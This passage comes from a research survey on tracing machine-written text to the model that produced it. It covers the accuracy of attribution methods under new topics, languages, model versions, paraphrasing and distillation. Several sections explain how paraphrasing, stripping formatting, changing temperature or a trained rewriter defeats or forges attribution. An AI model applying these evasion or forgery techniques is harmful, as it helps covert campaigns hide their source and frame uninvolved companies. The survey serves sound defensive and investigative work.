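The distance is 0 for identical tables and 1 for tables with no filled cells in common. For the two nine-token texts it is 0.88.

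For TRACE, Shetty and colleagues make a separate reference table for each training book. They compare the disputed book with every table and name the model that wrote the closest match. If the closest match is farther away than a threshold, which they set on a separate group of books, they don't name a model. This lets TRACE handle open-set cases, where the true model may not be among the candidates.

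In a test with 10 to 35 training books per model, the rank tables reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 and the entropy tables 0.91. Classifiers that used only a book's average rank or average entropy scored 0.27 and 0.33. The gap may not be due to token order, because a table gives the classifier 2,500 numbers and an average gives it one. Extending the tables to three tokens in a row made the results worse, since the counts were spread over many more cells.

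The size of the tables also explains why TRACE needs so much text. A 70-token post on X has only 69 pairs to spread over 2,500 cells. Performance levelled off at about 10,000 tokens per book for the entropy tables and 50,000 for the rank tables, and Shetty and colleagues describe texts below 10,000 tokens as an open problem. With three to five training books per model, the entropy tables' score fell from 0.91 to 0.60.

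### Tests with guaranteed error rates

Researchers measured the error rates of ATLAS and TRACE on particular collections of text, and the rates may be higher on other texts. Radvand and colleagues wanted error rates they could prove in advance. Their tests use the surprise of each token, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6.

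One test compares two lists of known candidate models, such as those a company has approved and those it has banned. It calculates the text's average surprise under each model and attributes the text to the banned list if a banned model gives the lowest average. ATLAS avoids this plain average, but this test uses probabilities from the candidates themselves, so errors in imitating them can't affect the result.

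The proof rests on two assumptions. One is that each model gives every token either a probability of zero or at least some fixed minimum, which is roughly true because computers round off tiny numbers. The other is that the models differ enough. If model B wrote the text, its average surprise under a rival A exceeds its average surprise under B by an amount that settles near the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions:

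$$D(p_B \,\|\, p_A) = \sum_{y} p_B(y) \log \frac{p_B(y)}{p_A(y)}$$

Radvand and colleagues prove that if this average stays above a fixed minimum, the upper limits on the rates of false positives and missed cases both shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. The limit on one of these error rates grows in proportion to the number of models on a list.

Their other test covers cases in which only one candidate is known, for example when a university suspects that a student used a particular model. It relies on the fact that a model's own predictions imply how surprising its text should be. Suppose model A gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If A draws the token, the surprise is 0.69 half the time and 1.39 half the time, or 1.04 on average. That average is the entropy of A's prediction. Over hundreds of tokens, the actual surprise of a text by A should come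 close to the average entropy. Other writers tend to choose tokens that A considers improbable, which pushes the actual surprise higher. The test attributes the text to A if

$$\left| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log p_A(y_t) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H_t \right| \le \tau$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of A's prediction at token $t$ and $\tau$ is a tolerance that the user chooses.

The limit on missed cases holds whenever A wrote the text. The limit on false positives holds only if the gap between surprise and entropy under the other source is larger than a fixed amount, and the tolerance is less than half that amount. A university cannot check this for a student whose normal writing it has never measured. The false-positive limit therefore doesn't protect people whose writing is too similar to the model's, who are the most at risk of a false accusation.

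The proved limits also require far more text than the tests need in practice. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and any realistic tolerance, the formula for missed cases simplifies to

$$P(\text{miss}) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{n\tau^2}{(8.16 \ln V)^2}\right)$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.5, lowering this limit to 1% takes about 187,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of tokens needed. In experiments, 30 to 150 tokens were usually enough to bring the detection rate within two percentage points of its level at 150 tokens, and passages in the style of Wikipedia needed more than news or stories. The guarantee does not cover these figures because they, too, were measured on particular texts.

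No cleverer test could avoid the need for length when two models are very similar. Radvand and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which each model draws its tokens independently from fixed probabilities:

$$\text{false positive rate} + \text{miss rate} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} e^{-n D}$$

$D$ is the per-token divergence between the two models. If $D$ were 0.01, the two error rates for a 70-token post would add up to at least 25%, whatever the method. For 500 tokens, they would add up to at least 0.3%.

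Their experiments show the same difficulty with related models. They gave Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen the first 30 tokens of news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, and had each model continue to 300 tokens. The comparison test wrongly attributed at most 2% of texts to the model in question. It missed 14% of Llama 3's news texts and 10% of its Wikipedia texts, but at most 4% of each other model's texts. Llama 2 and Llama 3 were the only models in the experiment from the same family.

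### Why access to the probabilities matters

Radvand and colleagues can calculate exact token probabilities for open-weight models because anyone can run them. When a provider doesn't release these probabilities, as with Anthropic's Claude, a tester can estimate them by giving the model the text up to some point, sampling the next token many times and counting the results. In most of the Radvand team's experiments, estimates from a thousand samples per position nearly matched the exact probabilities. For a 300-token text, that means 300,000 short requests for each candidate model. To keep the mathematical guarantee, the proof requires over 20 billion samples per position for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

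The tests assume that the investigator has the prompt as well as access to the model. In the experiments, the models continued an article, so its opening served as the prompt. But when an operator tells a chatbot to complain about tariffs in the voice of a Texan farmer, only the complaint appears online. Without the instruction, the chatbot's probabilities differ from the ones it used to write the post, so the test may wrongly attribute the post to another source.

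A tester with no access to the candidate model can score the text with another model instead. Radvand and colleagues tried this with a small Falcon model and caught 82.5% of unaltered machine texts from other models, at a false positive rate of 5%. But this method only separates machine text from human text and cannot identify which model wrote it, and the guarantees no longer apply.

### What each method needs

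| | ATLAS | TRACE | Statistical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 1,000 to 30,000 short texts per family | 3 to 35 books per model | None |
| Access to the candidate model | Only its output | Only its output | Exact probabilities, or about 1,000 samples per token |
| Text length | 90 to 220 words in the main tests | At least 10,000 tokens | 30 to 150 tokens usually enough in experiments; far more for the guarantee |
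| Prompt | Not needed | Not needed | Assumed known |
| Source outside the list | Picks a family anyway | Can give no name | The single-model test can answer "not this model" |

Because of these requirements, each method suits a different kind of investigation. TRACE suits a publisher that suspects a whole book is machine-written. The statistical tests suit an organisation checking for text from a model it can run itself, with prompts it can guess or has on file. ATLAS comes closest to suiting an investigation of a covert social media campaign, because anyone with an ordinary account can collect sample texts from GPT or Claude.

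Even so, a 280-character post is much shorter than anything in the main tests of ATLAS. An investigator could combine an account's posts, and twenty would come to about 1,400 tokens, but this works only if the same model wrote them all.

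## How well does attribution work on new topics, languages and model versions?

Scores of 97% or more, like those of Sun and colleagues' classifier and ATLAS, come from tests whose texts closely resemble the training texts, with the same models, the same kind of prompts and usually the same topics. The posts investigators examine rarely match the training texts so closely. They may cover a new subject, be in another language, or come from a newly released model version. Researchers call such a difference between training and test texts a distribution shift, and how much it lowers accuracy depends on what has changed.

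### New topics and new model versions

Ko and colleagues built MAABench to measure how much each kind of change hurts attribution. It contains 228,520 machine-written texts of 90 to 220 words, from four successive versions of each of five model families. Every method trains only on the oldest version in each family (GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6, for example) and is tested on the three newer ones. The texts cover six domains. Methods train on news stories, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews, and the researchers held back patent abstracts and forum questions for testing. All five families received the same prompts, which gave details such as a headline or a product's name but never the human-written text that went with them.

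| What differs from the training texts | ATLAS | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Topic and style of prompt | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Model version | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Topic, style of prompt and model version | 74.3% | 65.3% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 20% |

The rival in each row is the best of nine other methods. For new model versions, it is Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned embedding, which Ko and colleagues rebuilt around a model the same size as ATLAS's. In the other two cases, it is a classifier called DA-MTL.

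The new-topic texts also came from a different kind of prompt, which told the model to write as "a patent specialist" or "a member of an online Q&A community". ATLAS lost less than two points to the new topics and the personas together, so probably neither has much effect by itself. But these personas are mild, and the operator of a fake account is more likely to ask for a character with opinions, a dialect and spelling mistakes. Modarres and colleagues found a somewhat larger loss with their simpler classifier. Its accuracy averaged 75.5% when they trained it on three collections of prompts and tested it on a fourth, against 81.4% when all four were in the training mix.

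A new model version lowers accuracy much more, and accuracy keeps falling with each release after the one used in training. The four competing methods built on fine-tuned neural networks all scored above 99% on familiar texts and between 70% and 72% on new versions. StatEnsemble, which classifies a text by eight summary statistics, fell from 74% to 39%.

ATLAS's most common mistake was attributing other models' texts to Claude. It did this with 32.5% of texts from newer Gemini versions and 13.7% of texts from newer GPT versions. When the topic and prompt were also new, the shares rose to 52.5% and 24.2%. ATLAS still recognised more than 92% of Claude's own texts. But the test had equally many texts from each family, so in the hardest setting ATLAS labelled about 77 Gemini and GPT texts as Claude's for every 100 texts Claude had written. At most 57% of its "Claude" verdicts in that setting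 were therefore correct.

More training text from the old versions helps only a little. Increasing it from 1,000 to 30,000 texts per family raised ATLAS's accuracy on new versions from 80.1% to 84.4%. Retraining on the new versions should help more, but an operator can switch to a new model on the day it comes out.

The newer models seem to keep a recognisable family style. In Desai and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.2, without special training, named the right company for nearly all Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts. That test used different texts and models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of what ATLAS learned from a single version of each family was specific to that version.

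Detecting machine text is far less sensitive to these changes than attributing it to a specific model. When the topic, prompt and model version were all new, ATLAS detected 97% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%. That result depended on training with MAABench's own texts. Four ready-made detectors had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.80 in the same setting.

### When a person supplied the material

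Ko and colleagues also tested ATLAS on OpenTuringBench, a collection of news articles generated by seven open-weight models with 3.8 to 10.7 billion parameters. Each variation of the benchmark changes one aspect of how the test texts were produced.

| What changes in the test texts | ATLAS | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Versions with about 70 billion weights replace two of the small models | 99.7% | 99.5% |
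| Each model rewrites its own earlier text | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| Essays replace news | 95.7% | 62.2% |
| The sampling temperature is higher | 89.7% | 84.4% |
| Models revise and continue text by a person | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Random guessing | 14.3% | 14.3% |

ATLAS's score fell ten points at the higher temperature, and its closest rival's fell fifteen. Sun and colleagues had found that temperature leaves only a faint trace in a text, but a classifier can still make mistakes on text generated at a temperature it wasn't trained on. An operator can therefore make attribution slightly harder by changing only the temperature.

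The drop to 41.9% has a simpler cause. A person began these texts and a model revised and continued them, so they have two authors, but the test counts only the model as the correct answer. The person's words lack the model's typical patterns and dilute those in the rest of the text. Ko and colleagues suggest that for such texts it is better to ask which author contributed which part.

Attribution is also less accurate when a model writes the whole text but has to stay close to material it was given, as in Modarres and colleagues' rewriting tasks. Accuracy on those tasks averaged 36%, compared with 95% on advice, but varied widely between models. The classifier recognised 75% of the passages rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 12.5% each for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, the rate expected from guessing among eight models. Each of these figures is based on only 40 prompts.

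The rewritten passages still showed the models' habits. For each prompt, Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' replies and subtracted that average from each reply's embedding, which removes most of what the replies share, especially their content. A classifier using only embeddings then improved from 30% to 49% on rewriting and from 26% to 53% on syntheses of source notes. An investigator could do the same only with the prompt and a reply to it from every candidate model.

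### Short texts

Accuracy falls as texts get shorter, and falls further when the texts have been altered. Modarres and colleagues took replies of at least 400 words and tested the classifier on part of each. In their hardest version of the test, another model had paraphrased the replies and software had removed punctuation and formatting. Accuracy was then about 22% on fifty words from the beginning or middle of a reply, about 27% on fifty words from the end, and about 50% on the whole reply. Guessing would give 12.5%. Accuracy on unaltered replies was higher at every length and rose with length in the same way.

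Fifty words roughly fill a 280-character post. Lu and colleagues' SSLA did much better on texts of that length, with a macro-F1 above 0.80, but those were unaltered news texts from the same collection as its training data. On a 50-word post by a new model, ATLAS is unlikely to exceed the 84% it reached on MAABench's longer texts.

### Other languages and program code

Models have distinguishable habits in other languages too. Modarres and colleagues translated their prompts into Persian and Mandarin Chinese and collected replies from the same eight models. Classifiers trained and tested in the same language did slightly better in Persian and Chinese than in English. Classifiers trained in one language and tested in another did far worse.

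| Training language | Tested on English | Tested on Chinese | Tested on Persian |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81% | 39% | 35% |
| Chinese | 36% | 84% | 36% |
| Persian | 20% | 35% | 86% |

Part of the loss comes from leaving out word frequencies. They were the most useful feature within English, but a Persian word list doesn't help with an English text, so the researchers excluded them from the cross-language tests. Those tests used only layout, some grammar and an embedding of the meaning.

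*Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution in 18 languages, using news articles written by people and by seven older language models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. After training on all 18 languages, the best method reached a macro-F1 of 0.93, where guessing among the eight sources would give 0.125. When methods were trained on a single language and tested on all 18, the best scores were 0.43 after training on English, 0.56 on Spanish and 0.68 on Russian.

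These gaps are partly due to the amount of training data, which was about 8,000 texts for one language and about 143,000 for all of them. Variety also helps, since training on a mixture of English, Spanish and Russian gave a score of 0.72 with no more text in total than one language alone.

La Cava and colleagues think Russian worked well as a training language because its many word endings may lead classifiers to learn deeper patterns than English does. Russian also had an advantage because eight of the 18 test languages are Slavic. But training on Russian gave the best results for Hungarian, Greek, Arabic and Chinese too, so being related to the test languages cannot be the whole explanation. Training on English worked poorly, and English text was among the harder to attribute, even for classifiers trained on all 18 languages. The researchers suspect that models write more alike in English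 because they are most fluent in it.

Investigators therefore can't predict from a method's high score on English benchmarks how well it will handle an Arabic or Chinese campaign. Training texts in the campaign's language matter more, and anyone who can query the candidate models can collect them.

Code gives a model less freedom than prose because the compiler restricts its form, but classifiers can still tell models apart by the code they write. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) introduced LLM-AuthorBench, a collection of 32,000 C programs by eight models. A fine-tuned classifier distinguished five of the models with 95.4% accuracy and GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy. Both tests used the same programming language and models as the training data, so the scores don't measure how well the classifier handles new ones.

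### When the true model is not on the list

A method that has to choose from a list gives no warning when the true source is missing from it. Many classifiers give each candidate $k$ a raw score $s_k$ and turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

This formula depends only on the differences between the scores. If three candidates score 6, 3 and 2, the classifier reports 94% for the first. It also reports 94% if the text resembles none of them and they score −6, −9 and −10. ATLAS likewise compares its five families only with one another, so its top score identifies the closest family but gives little indication of how close it is.

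Shetty and colleagues tested attribution with a missing source on GhostWriteBench, the book collection they used to develop TRACE. It contains 325 books by ten models, averaging 49,000 words. For each book, the model wrote an outline and then the text in sections, guided by a running summary and sample passages from old books. The researchers removed 1,500 tokens from both ends of every book so that a title page or stock ending could not reveal the model.

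In the unseen-author test, each method was trained on books by nine models and tested on books by the tenth, leaving out each model in turn. A method could decline to name a model when its confidence fell below a threshold, and this was the correct answer for books by the left-out model. The table gives macro-F1 scores for methods with 10 to 35 training books per model.

| Method | Known models, familiar genres | Known models, new genres | Absent model |
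|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of short sequences of characters and grammatical tags | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| DeTeCtive, a neural network that groups texts by source | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| TRACE, entropy version | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

TRACE's lead on absent models is uncertain, because its score and DeTeCtive's each varied by about 0.2 between random splits of the data. TRACE's score also depended heavily on which model was absent, at 0.99 for DeepSeek and 0.17 for Qwen3-Max.

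Shetty and colleagues also mixed books by known and absent models and measured how often a method was more confident about the known ones. The sequence counts had an AUC of 0.90 on this test, close to TRACE's 0.92. The counts therefore captured most of the information needed, and their 0.28 came from a badly placed threshold. A good threshold is hard to set without text by the model it is supposed to exclude.

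An author missing from the list of candidates can also be a person. On books by ten human authors from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books, TRACE correctly declined to name an author every time, while DeTeCtive scored 0.16. The task may have been easy for TRACE, since old prose differs from a modern chatbot's in other ways besides being written by a person.

### Declining to answer

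Using a threshold to decide when to decline avoids some wrong answers but also loses some right ones. DeTeCtive scored 0.93 on books that known models wrote in new genres when it had to name a model, and 0.85 when it could decline.

Another approach is to run several classifiers and attribute a text only when they all agree. Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, tested this using three classifiers of different designs on 200,000 texts from the Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI families. The best single classifier misclassified 1,294 texts. Requiring all three classifiers to agree reduced the errors to 234 and left 2,113 texts (1.06%) unattributed. The researchers all work for Copyleaks, which sells AI-text detection, and so have a commercial interest in a good result.

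The improvement is real but smaller than it would be if the three classifiers made independent errors. In that case, all three would have been wrong together on less than one of the 200,000 texts. They agreed on a wrong answer 234 times, so they tend to get the same texts wrong.

Bitton and colleagues then tested the classifiers on texts by four models outside the four families, using 13,000 prompts. The classifiers disagreed on 99.3% of the texts by Microsoft's phi-4 and on all of those by Grok-1, as they should in a cautious system. Grok-1 was probably an easy case because its developer, xAI, released it as a base model without assistant training, so its text would look unlike any chatbot's.

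Declining to attribute a text is much harder when the model that wrote it is not among the candidates but writes like one of them. Ko and colleagues trained a version of ATLAS on GPT, Claude and Gemini alone, and rejected a text if none of the three imitations made it more probable than the unadapted base model did. This rule rejected 68% of the texts by Falcon3 and 75% of those by Granite, two small open-weight models. But it rejected only 0.2% of the texts by Grok 4.7 and 0.1% of those by Kimi K2.6. ATLAS attributed 92% of the Grok texts to GPT and 85% of the Kimi texts to Claude. Kimi is an open-weight Chinese model, of the kind that American officials say covert campaigns already use. An investigator with only those three candidates would have traced most posts from a campaign using Kimi to the wrong company.

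## What happens when the text has been paraphrased or its style changed?

In most of the tests so far, the classifier received the text exactly as the model wrote it, but people who post machine text often change it first. They may edit it by hand, have a second model rewrite it, or ask a model to copy somebody else's style. Hand editing mostly removes evidence of the source. A rewrite also adds the second model's habits, and a good imitation produces evidence that points to the wrong source.

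### Ordinary editing

Modarres and colleagues altered the replies of their eight models in stages. They first cut 15 words from each end of any reply longer than 50 words, where stock phrases tend to appear. Next they removed headings, lists, bold type and other formatting, and finally capital letters, punctuation and emojis. Separately, they had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase either about a third of the sentences in each reply or the whole reply. The hardest version applied all the removals to the full paraphrase.

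| Version of the reply | All signals | Word frequencies only | Length, layout and punctuation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81% | 80% | 52% |
| Opening and closing words cut | 76% | 76% | 49% |
| Formatting removed as well | 72% | 72% | 42% |
| Capitals and punctuation removed as well | 67% | 68% | 26% |
| A third of the sentences paraphrased | 78% | 74% | 51% |
| Fully paraphrased | 72% | 68% | 48% |
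| Fully paraphrased, then all the removals | 56% | 54% | 23% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Having GPT-4o mini paraphrase the text lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Cutting the ends and the formatting, as anyone might when pasting a reply into a post, lowered it by about 14. Doing both lowered it by 25, which suggests that the two changes remove mostly different evidence. GPT-4o mini had instructions to keep the tone and broad layout, so its paraphrases barely affected the layout counts, while cutting the ends and formatting halved the counts' accuracy.

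The 56% applies to whole replies, and accuracy on fifty words of the same text was only 22% to 27%. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy less in other languages. In both Persian and Chinese, accuracy was 79% on full paraphrases and 67% after the removals as well. The models may differ more in those languages, or GPT-4o mini may rewrite text in them less thoroughly.

Researchers can also train a classifier to tolerate small edits. Kulatilleke, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026), in *T5-CSBoost*, extended an earlier attribution classifier, T5-Sentinel, by adding a second training goal called a triplet loss. The software takes a text $a$, a second text $p$ from the same source and a third text $n$ from a different source, and computes an embedding for each. With $d$ as the distance between two embeddings and $m$ as a fixed margin, the usual form of the penalty is

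$$\max\left(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\right)$$

The penalty is zero only when the text from the other source is at least $m$ farther away than the text from the same source. Training therefore gathers each source's texts into a tight cluster, so a few changed words are less likely to push a text into a neighbouring one. Kulatilleke and colleagues report greater robustness to word and character changes of up to 90% intensity, as well as the best results so far on two standard collections, OpenLLMText and HC3. However, scattered edits are easier to handle than a rewrite because they don't bring in another model's style.

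### Rewriting by another model

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase their chatbots' replies, translate them into Chinese or summarise them in a paragraph.

| What the classifier received | Five chatbots | Four instruction-trained models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
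| Summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Accuracy above 90% after a complete rewrite is impressive, though the error rate for the chatbots roughly tripled, from 3% to 9%. Sun and colleagues conclude that a text's meaning identifies its source better than its exact wording does. The translations are stronger evidence for this than the paraphrases, because a paraphrase can keep much of the original vocabulary. But a translation can still keep the original's length, order and layout, so it doesn't fully isolate meaning.

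The interpretation of these figures depends on which texts the classifier was trained on. Sun and colleagues trained it on the rewritten texts. Modarres and colleagues do not state outright that they did the same, but they recomputed every feature for each altered version, which implies it. In both experiments, GPT-4o mini rewrote the texts of all the candidate models. Any patterns it added would therefore appear in both Claude's and Gemini's replies, so a classifier could distinguish them only by what remained of the originals.

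The results therefore measure how much evidence remains after a rewrite. To use that evidence, an investigator would have to find out or guess which program did the rewriting, then run sample texts from every candidate model through it. The 91% and the 72% do not measure how well a ready-made classifier would handle a kind of paraphrase it was not trained on. The gap between the two figures probably has more to do with the classifiers, since Sun and colleagues' method already performed far better on unaltered text.

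Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, tested attribution after paraphrasing with existing tools. They collected news, research abstracts, reviews, stories and forum posts written by people and by six language models of the time, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2. They trained classifiers on half of the original texts and paraphrased the other half three times in a row. The paraphrasers were ChatGPT and PaLM 2, which were also among the sources, and Dipper and Pegasus, which are built for paraphrasing. The table gives macro-F1 scores for the classifier that did best on unaltered text, a fine-tuned version of the older language model BERT. The original author counts as the right answer.

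| Paraphraser | Original | After one paraphrase | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Dipper | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Pegasus | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Most of the drop came with the first paraphrase. A simple classifier based on word frequencies started below BERT, at 0.61, but scored 0.35 after ChatGPT's first paraphrase, slightly better than BERT.

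Training on originals alone explains only part of the gap between these scores and Sun and colleagues' 91%. The models here are also much older, and each classifier had fewer than 500 training texts per source, compared with 10,000 in theirs. A clean comparison would train the same classifier both ways on the same texts. Still, a fall from 0.77 to 0.33 is so large that accuracy on unaltered text is a poor guide to how a classifier will perform on paraphrases.

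### Whose fingerprint does a paraphrased text carry?

Paraphrasing texts once with ChatGPT lowered the classifier's score by 57% when Tripto and colleagues counted the original author as correct, but by only about 7% when they counted ChatGPT as correct. The classifier mostly attributed ChatGPT's paraphrases to ChatGPT, whoever wrote the originals. It also tended to attribute PaLM 2's paraphrases to PaLM 2.

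The classifier's errors on Dipper's and Pegasus's paraphrases were spread more evenly over the candidates. That may be because these programs have a weaker style of their own, but neither was a candidate, so the classifier could not have attributed text to them anyway.

Together with Sun and colleagues' result, this means that a paraphrased text carries traces of both the original model and the paraphraser. A classifier trained on ordinary model output detects the paraphraser's traces. It can detect the original model's fainter traces only after training on other texts that went through the same paraphraser. If an investigator runs a standard tool on a campaign's posts and it labels them "GPT", the tool may have identified only the last model that processed them.

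The same ambiguity affects AI-text detection when a person wrote the original. On news articles, a fine-tuned detector scored 0.97 before paraphrasing. After a ChatGPT paraphrase, it scored 0.83 if a person's paraphrased article still counted as human and 0.60 if it counted as machine text. On paraphrased answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, it scored 0.51 if the text still counted as human and 0.88 if it counted as machine text. Tripto and colleagues found that paraphrasing changes the style of informal writing more than that of news or abstracts, and most social media posts are informal.

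They argue that who counts as the author depends on the purpose. In a plagiarism case the ideas matter, so the original author should count. In AI-text detection the style matters, so heavy paraphrasing should change the answer. For an investigator tracing a campaign, identifying the paraphraser can be more useful than identifying the original author. If a company runs the paraphraser and keeps usage records, the request to paraphrase will contain the original text.

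### Imitating a person

Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, asked whether a model can imitate a particular person's writing well enough to pass an authorship test. Their test represents each text by an embedding and counts of short character sequences, then measures the distance between two texts. It checks whether that distance is more typical of texts by the same author or by different authors. The test was right for 97.5% of 50,000 pairs of passages from student essays, and it wrongly matched 2.5% of the pairs by different people.

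Five open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral families then imitated 1,000 essay writers under each of four conditions.

| What the model had of the author's writing | Imitations accepted as the author's own |
|---|---|
| Only statistics about the style | 3% to 7% |
| One paragraph | 68% to 95% |
| Two paragraphs | 91% to 100% |
| The first half of an essay, to continue | 97% to 100% |

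When the models were given only statistics, their imitations did little better than an unrelated person's essay, but nearly all passed when the models were given two paragraphs. The larger models were not consistently better imitators than the smaller ones.

Topic may inflate some of these figures. The "same author" pairs used as the standard were the first and last 500 words of a single essay, so they shared a subject as well as a writer. A continuation also shares its subject with the first half, which probably helped it pass. In the one-paragraph condition, however, the researchers told the models to write about something else.

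The test also rejected some genuine writing more often than it rejected the imitations. On a second collection of more conversational essays, it rejected 27% of the pairs written by the same author. Jemama and Kumar state an accuracy of 94.5% for that collection, but the counts give 85%.

The imitations were still more predictable than human writing. Researchers often measure predictability with perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average surprise per token. A perplexity of 30 means that the scoring model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, the human essays averaged 29.5 and the machine-written ones about 15 or 16. Texts that imitated the author's style more closely did not consistently score nearer the human average.

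Perplexity helps to catch imitations but is too weak to settle whether a particular text is one. About 90% of the machine texts had a perplexity of 20 or less, and so did about 15% of the human ones. If one disputed essay in ten were an imitation, only 40% of the essays at or below 20 would be machine-written. The experiment used models from 2023 to 2025 and essays of several hundred words, and it did not test whether the imitations could be traced to specific models. It does show that a close match to a person's style is weak evidence that the person wrote the text if somebody else had a sample of their writing and a reason to copy it.

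### Imitating another model

A model's style can also be forged. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarise the same news stories, research papers, chat conversations and how-to guides. Classifiers trained on the summaries identified the right model 85.9% of the time. The researchers then used a small model, trained for the purpose, to rewrite each summary to pass as a particular other model's work. The small model never had access to the classifiers used to test the results.

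The two measurements that matter here are how often the classifiers stopped attributing text to its true source and how often they attributed it to the model the forger had chosen.

| | True source no longer named | Chosen model named |
|---|---|---|
| Six earlier rewriting methods | At least 61% | 20% to 33% |
| Purpose-built rewriter | 86% | 61% |
| Random guessing among four models | 75% | 25% |

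The last row is the chance baseline, calculated by simple arithmetic. The earlier methods did little more than cause misclassifications, since their text was attributed to the chosen model about as often as expected by chance. The purpose-built rewriter's text was attributed to the chosen model more than twice as often as chance, which amounts to planting false evidence.

The forgeries' success varied with the model they imitated and the type of text. The classifiers accepted forgeries of Claude 39.7% of the time, compared with 64% to 70% for the other three models. For Claude, the rate was 5% on research papers and 70% on news. The forgeries kept to the facts of the source documents about as well as the better earlier rewrites did. When Yuan and colleagues compared only rewrites of similar accuracy, the success rate stayed at about 61%.

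Adding Gemma, an open-weight Google model, to the classifiers' list of candidates initially cut the rewriter's success rate on news from 70% to 41%. After Yuan and colleagues trained the rewriter further on Gemma's summaries, it passed them off as a chosen commercial model's work 68% of the time.

This last result is the most relevant to investigations, because a forger could run an open-weight model privately and produce text that gets attributed to a commercial one. Yuan and colleagues consider a fraud in which a service charges for an expensive model but supplies a cheap one. The operator of a covert campaign could have a similar motive for directing suspicion at an uninvolved company.

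The experiment covers only summaries, and its classifiers were trained only on unmodified text, so a classifier also trained on forgeries might do better. Anthropic could also check a post that a classifier had attributed to Claude by searching its own usage records, since a forged style doesn't create a matching entry there.

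## Can fine-tuned and distilled models be traced to the original?

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and a company can distill a rival's model by training a new one on its outputs. An investigator may then need to distinguish the resulting model from closely related ones or identify the model it came from. Both can be possible at once, because a distilled model may write differently from the model it was trained on and still be more similar to that model than to any other.

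### Telling close relatives apart

Models in one family share much of their training, so their styles should differ less than those of rival companies' models. Sun and colleagues tested this on four sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model family. Their classifier picked the right size for 59.8% of texts. Guessing would score 25%, and accuracy was 96.3% for their four instruction-trained models from different families. For pairs of sizes, accuracy ranged from 63.1% (14 billion weights against 32 billion) to 85.5% (14 billion against 72 billion). Post-training changed the writing much more than size did. The classifier distinguished the smallest model's base version from its instruction-trained version 96.8% of the time.

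Modarres and colleagues compared pairs of related models using all their signals combined, then repeated the test on their hardest version of the replies, which had been paraphrased and stripped of formatting and punctuation. Random guessing between two models would be right 50% of the time.

| Pair | Relationship | Unaltered replies | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Same release, different size | 61% | 55% |
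| Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B | Same size, later release | 66% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | Later generation | 72% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | Teacher and student | 75% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 27B and 2B | Teacher and student | 78% | 63% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | Teacher and student | 99.6% | 83% |

Of the six Llama pairs, the 8B and 70B models from the same release were the hardest to tell apart, although the 70B model has almost nine times as many weights. In other families, the classifier separated two releases of Mistral Small 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4 83% of the time, but the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3 only 62% of the time.

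An accuracy of 61% on one reply is nearly useless, but an account may post many replies. If the same model wrote 25 of them and the classifier's errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 87% of the time. Posts from one account tend to share a topic and a prompt, so the errors probably aren't independent and the real gain would be smaller.

Distilled students could still be told apart from their teachers. The Llama student was easier to separate from its teacher than any two ordinary Llama models were from each other. The near-perfect score for the Mistral pair may come from simple surface differences, though. Counts of length, layout, punctuation and repetition separated that pair 99% of the time, and still 98% after the researchers removed all layout and punctuation, leaving only length and repetition. A paraphrase of similar length cut the accuracy of these counts to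 73%, so one plausible explanation is that the student repeats itself.

### Strengthening an adaptation step by step

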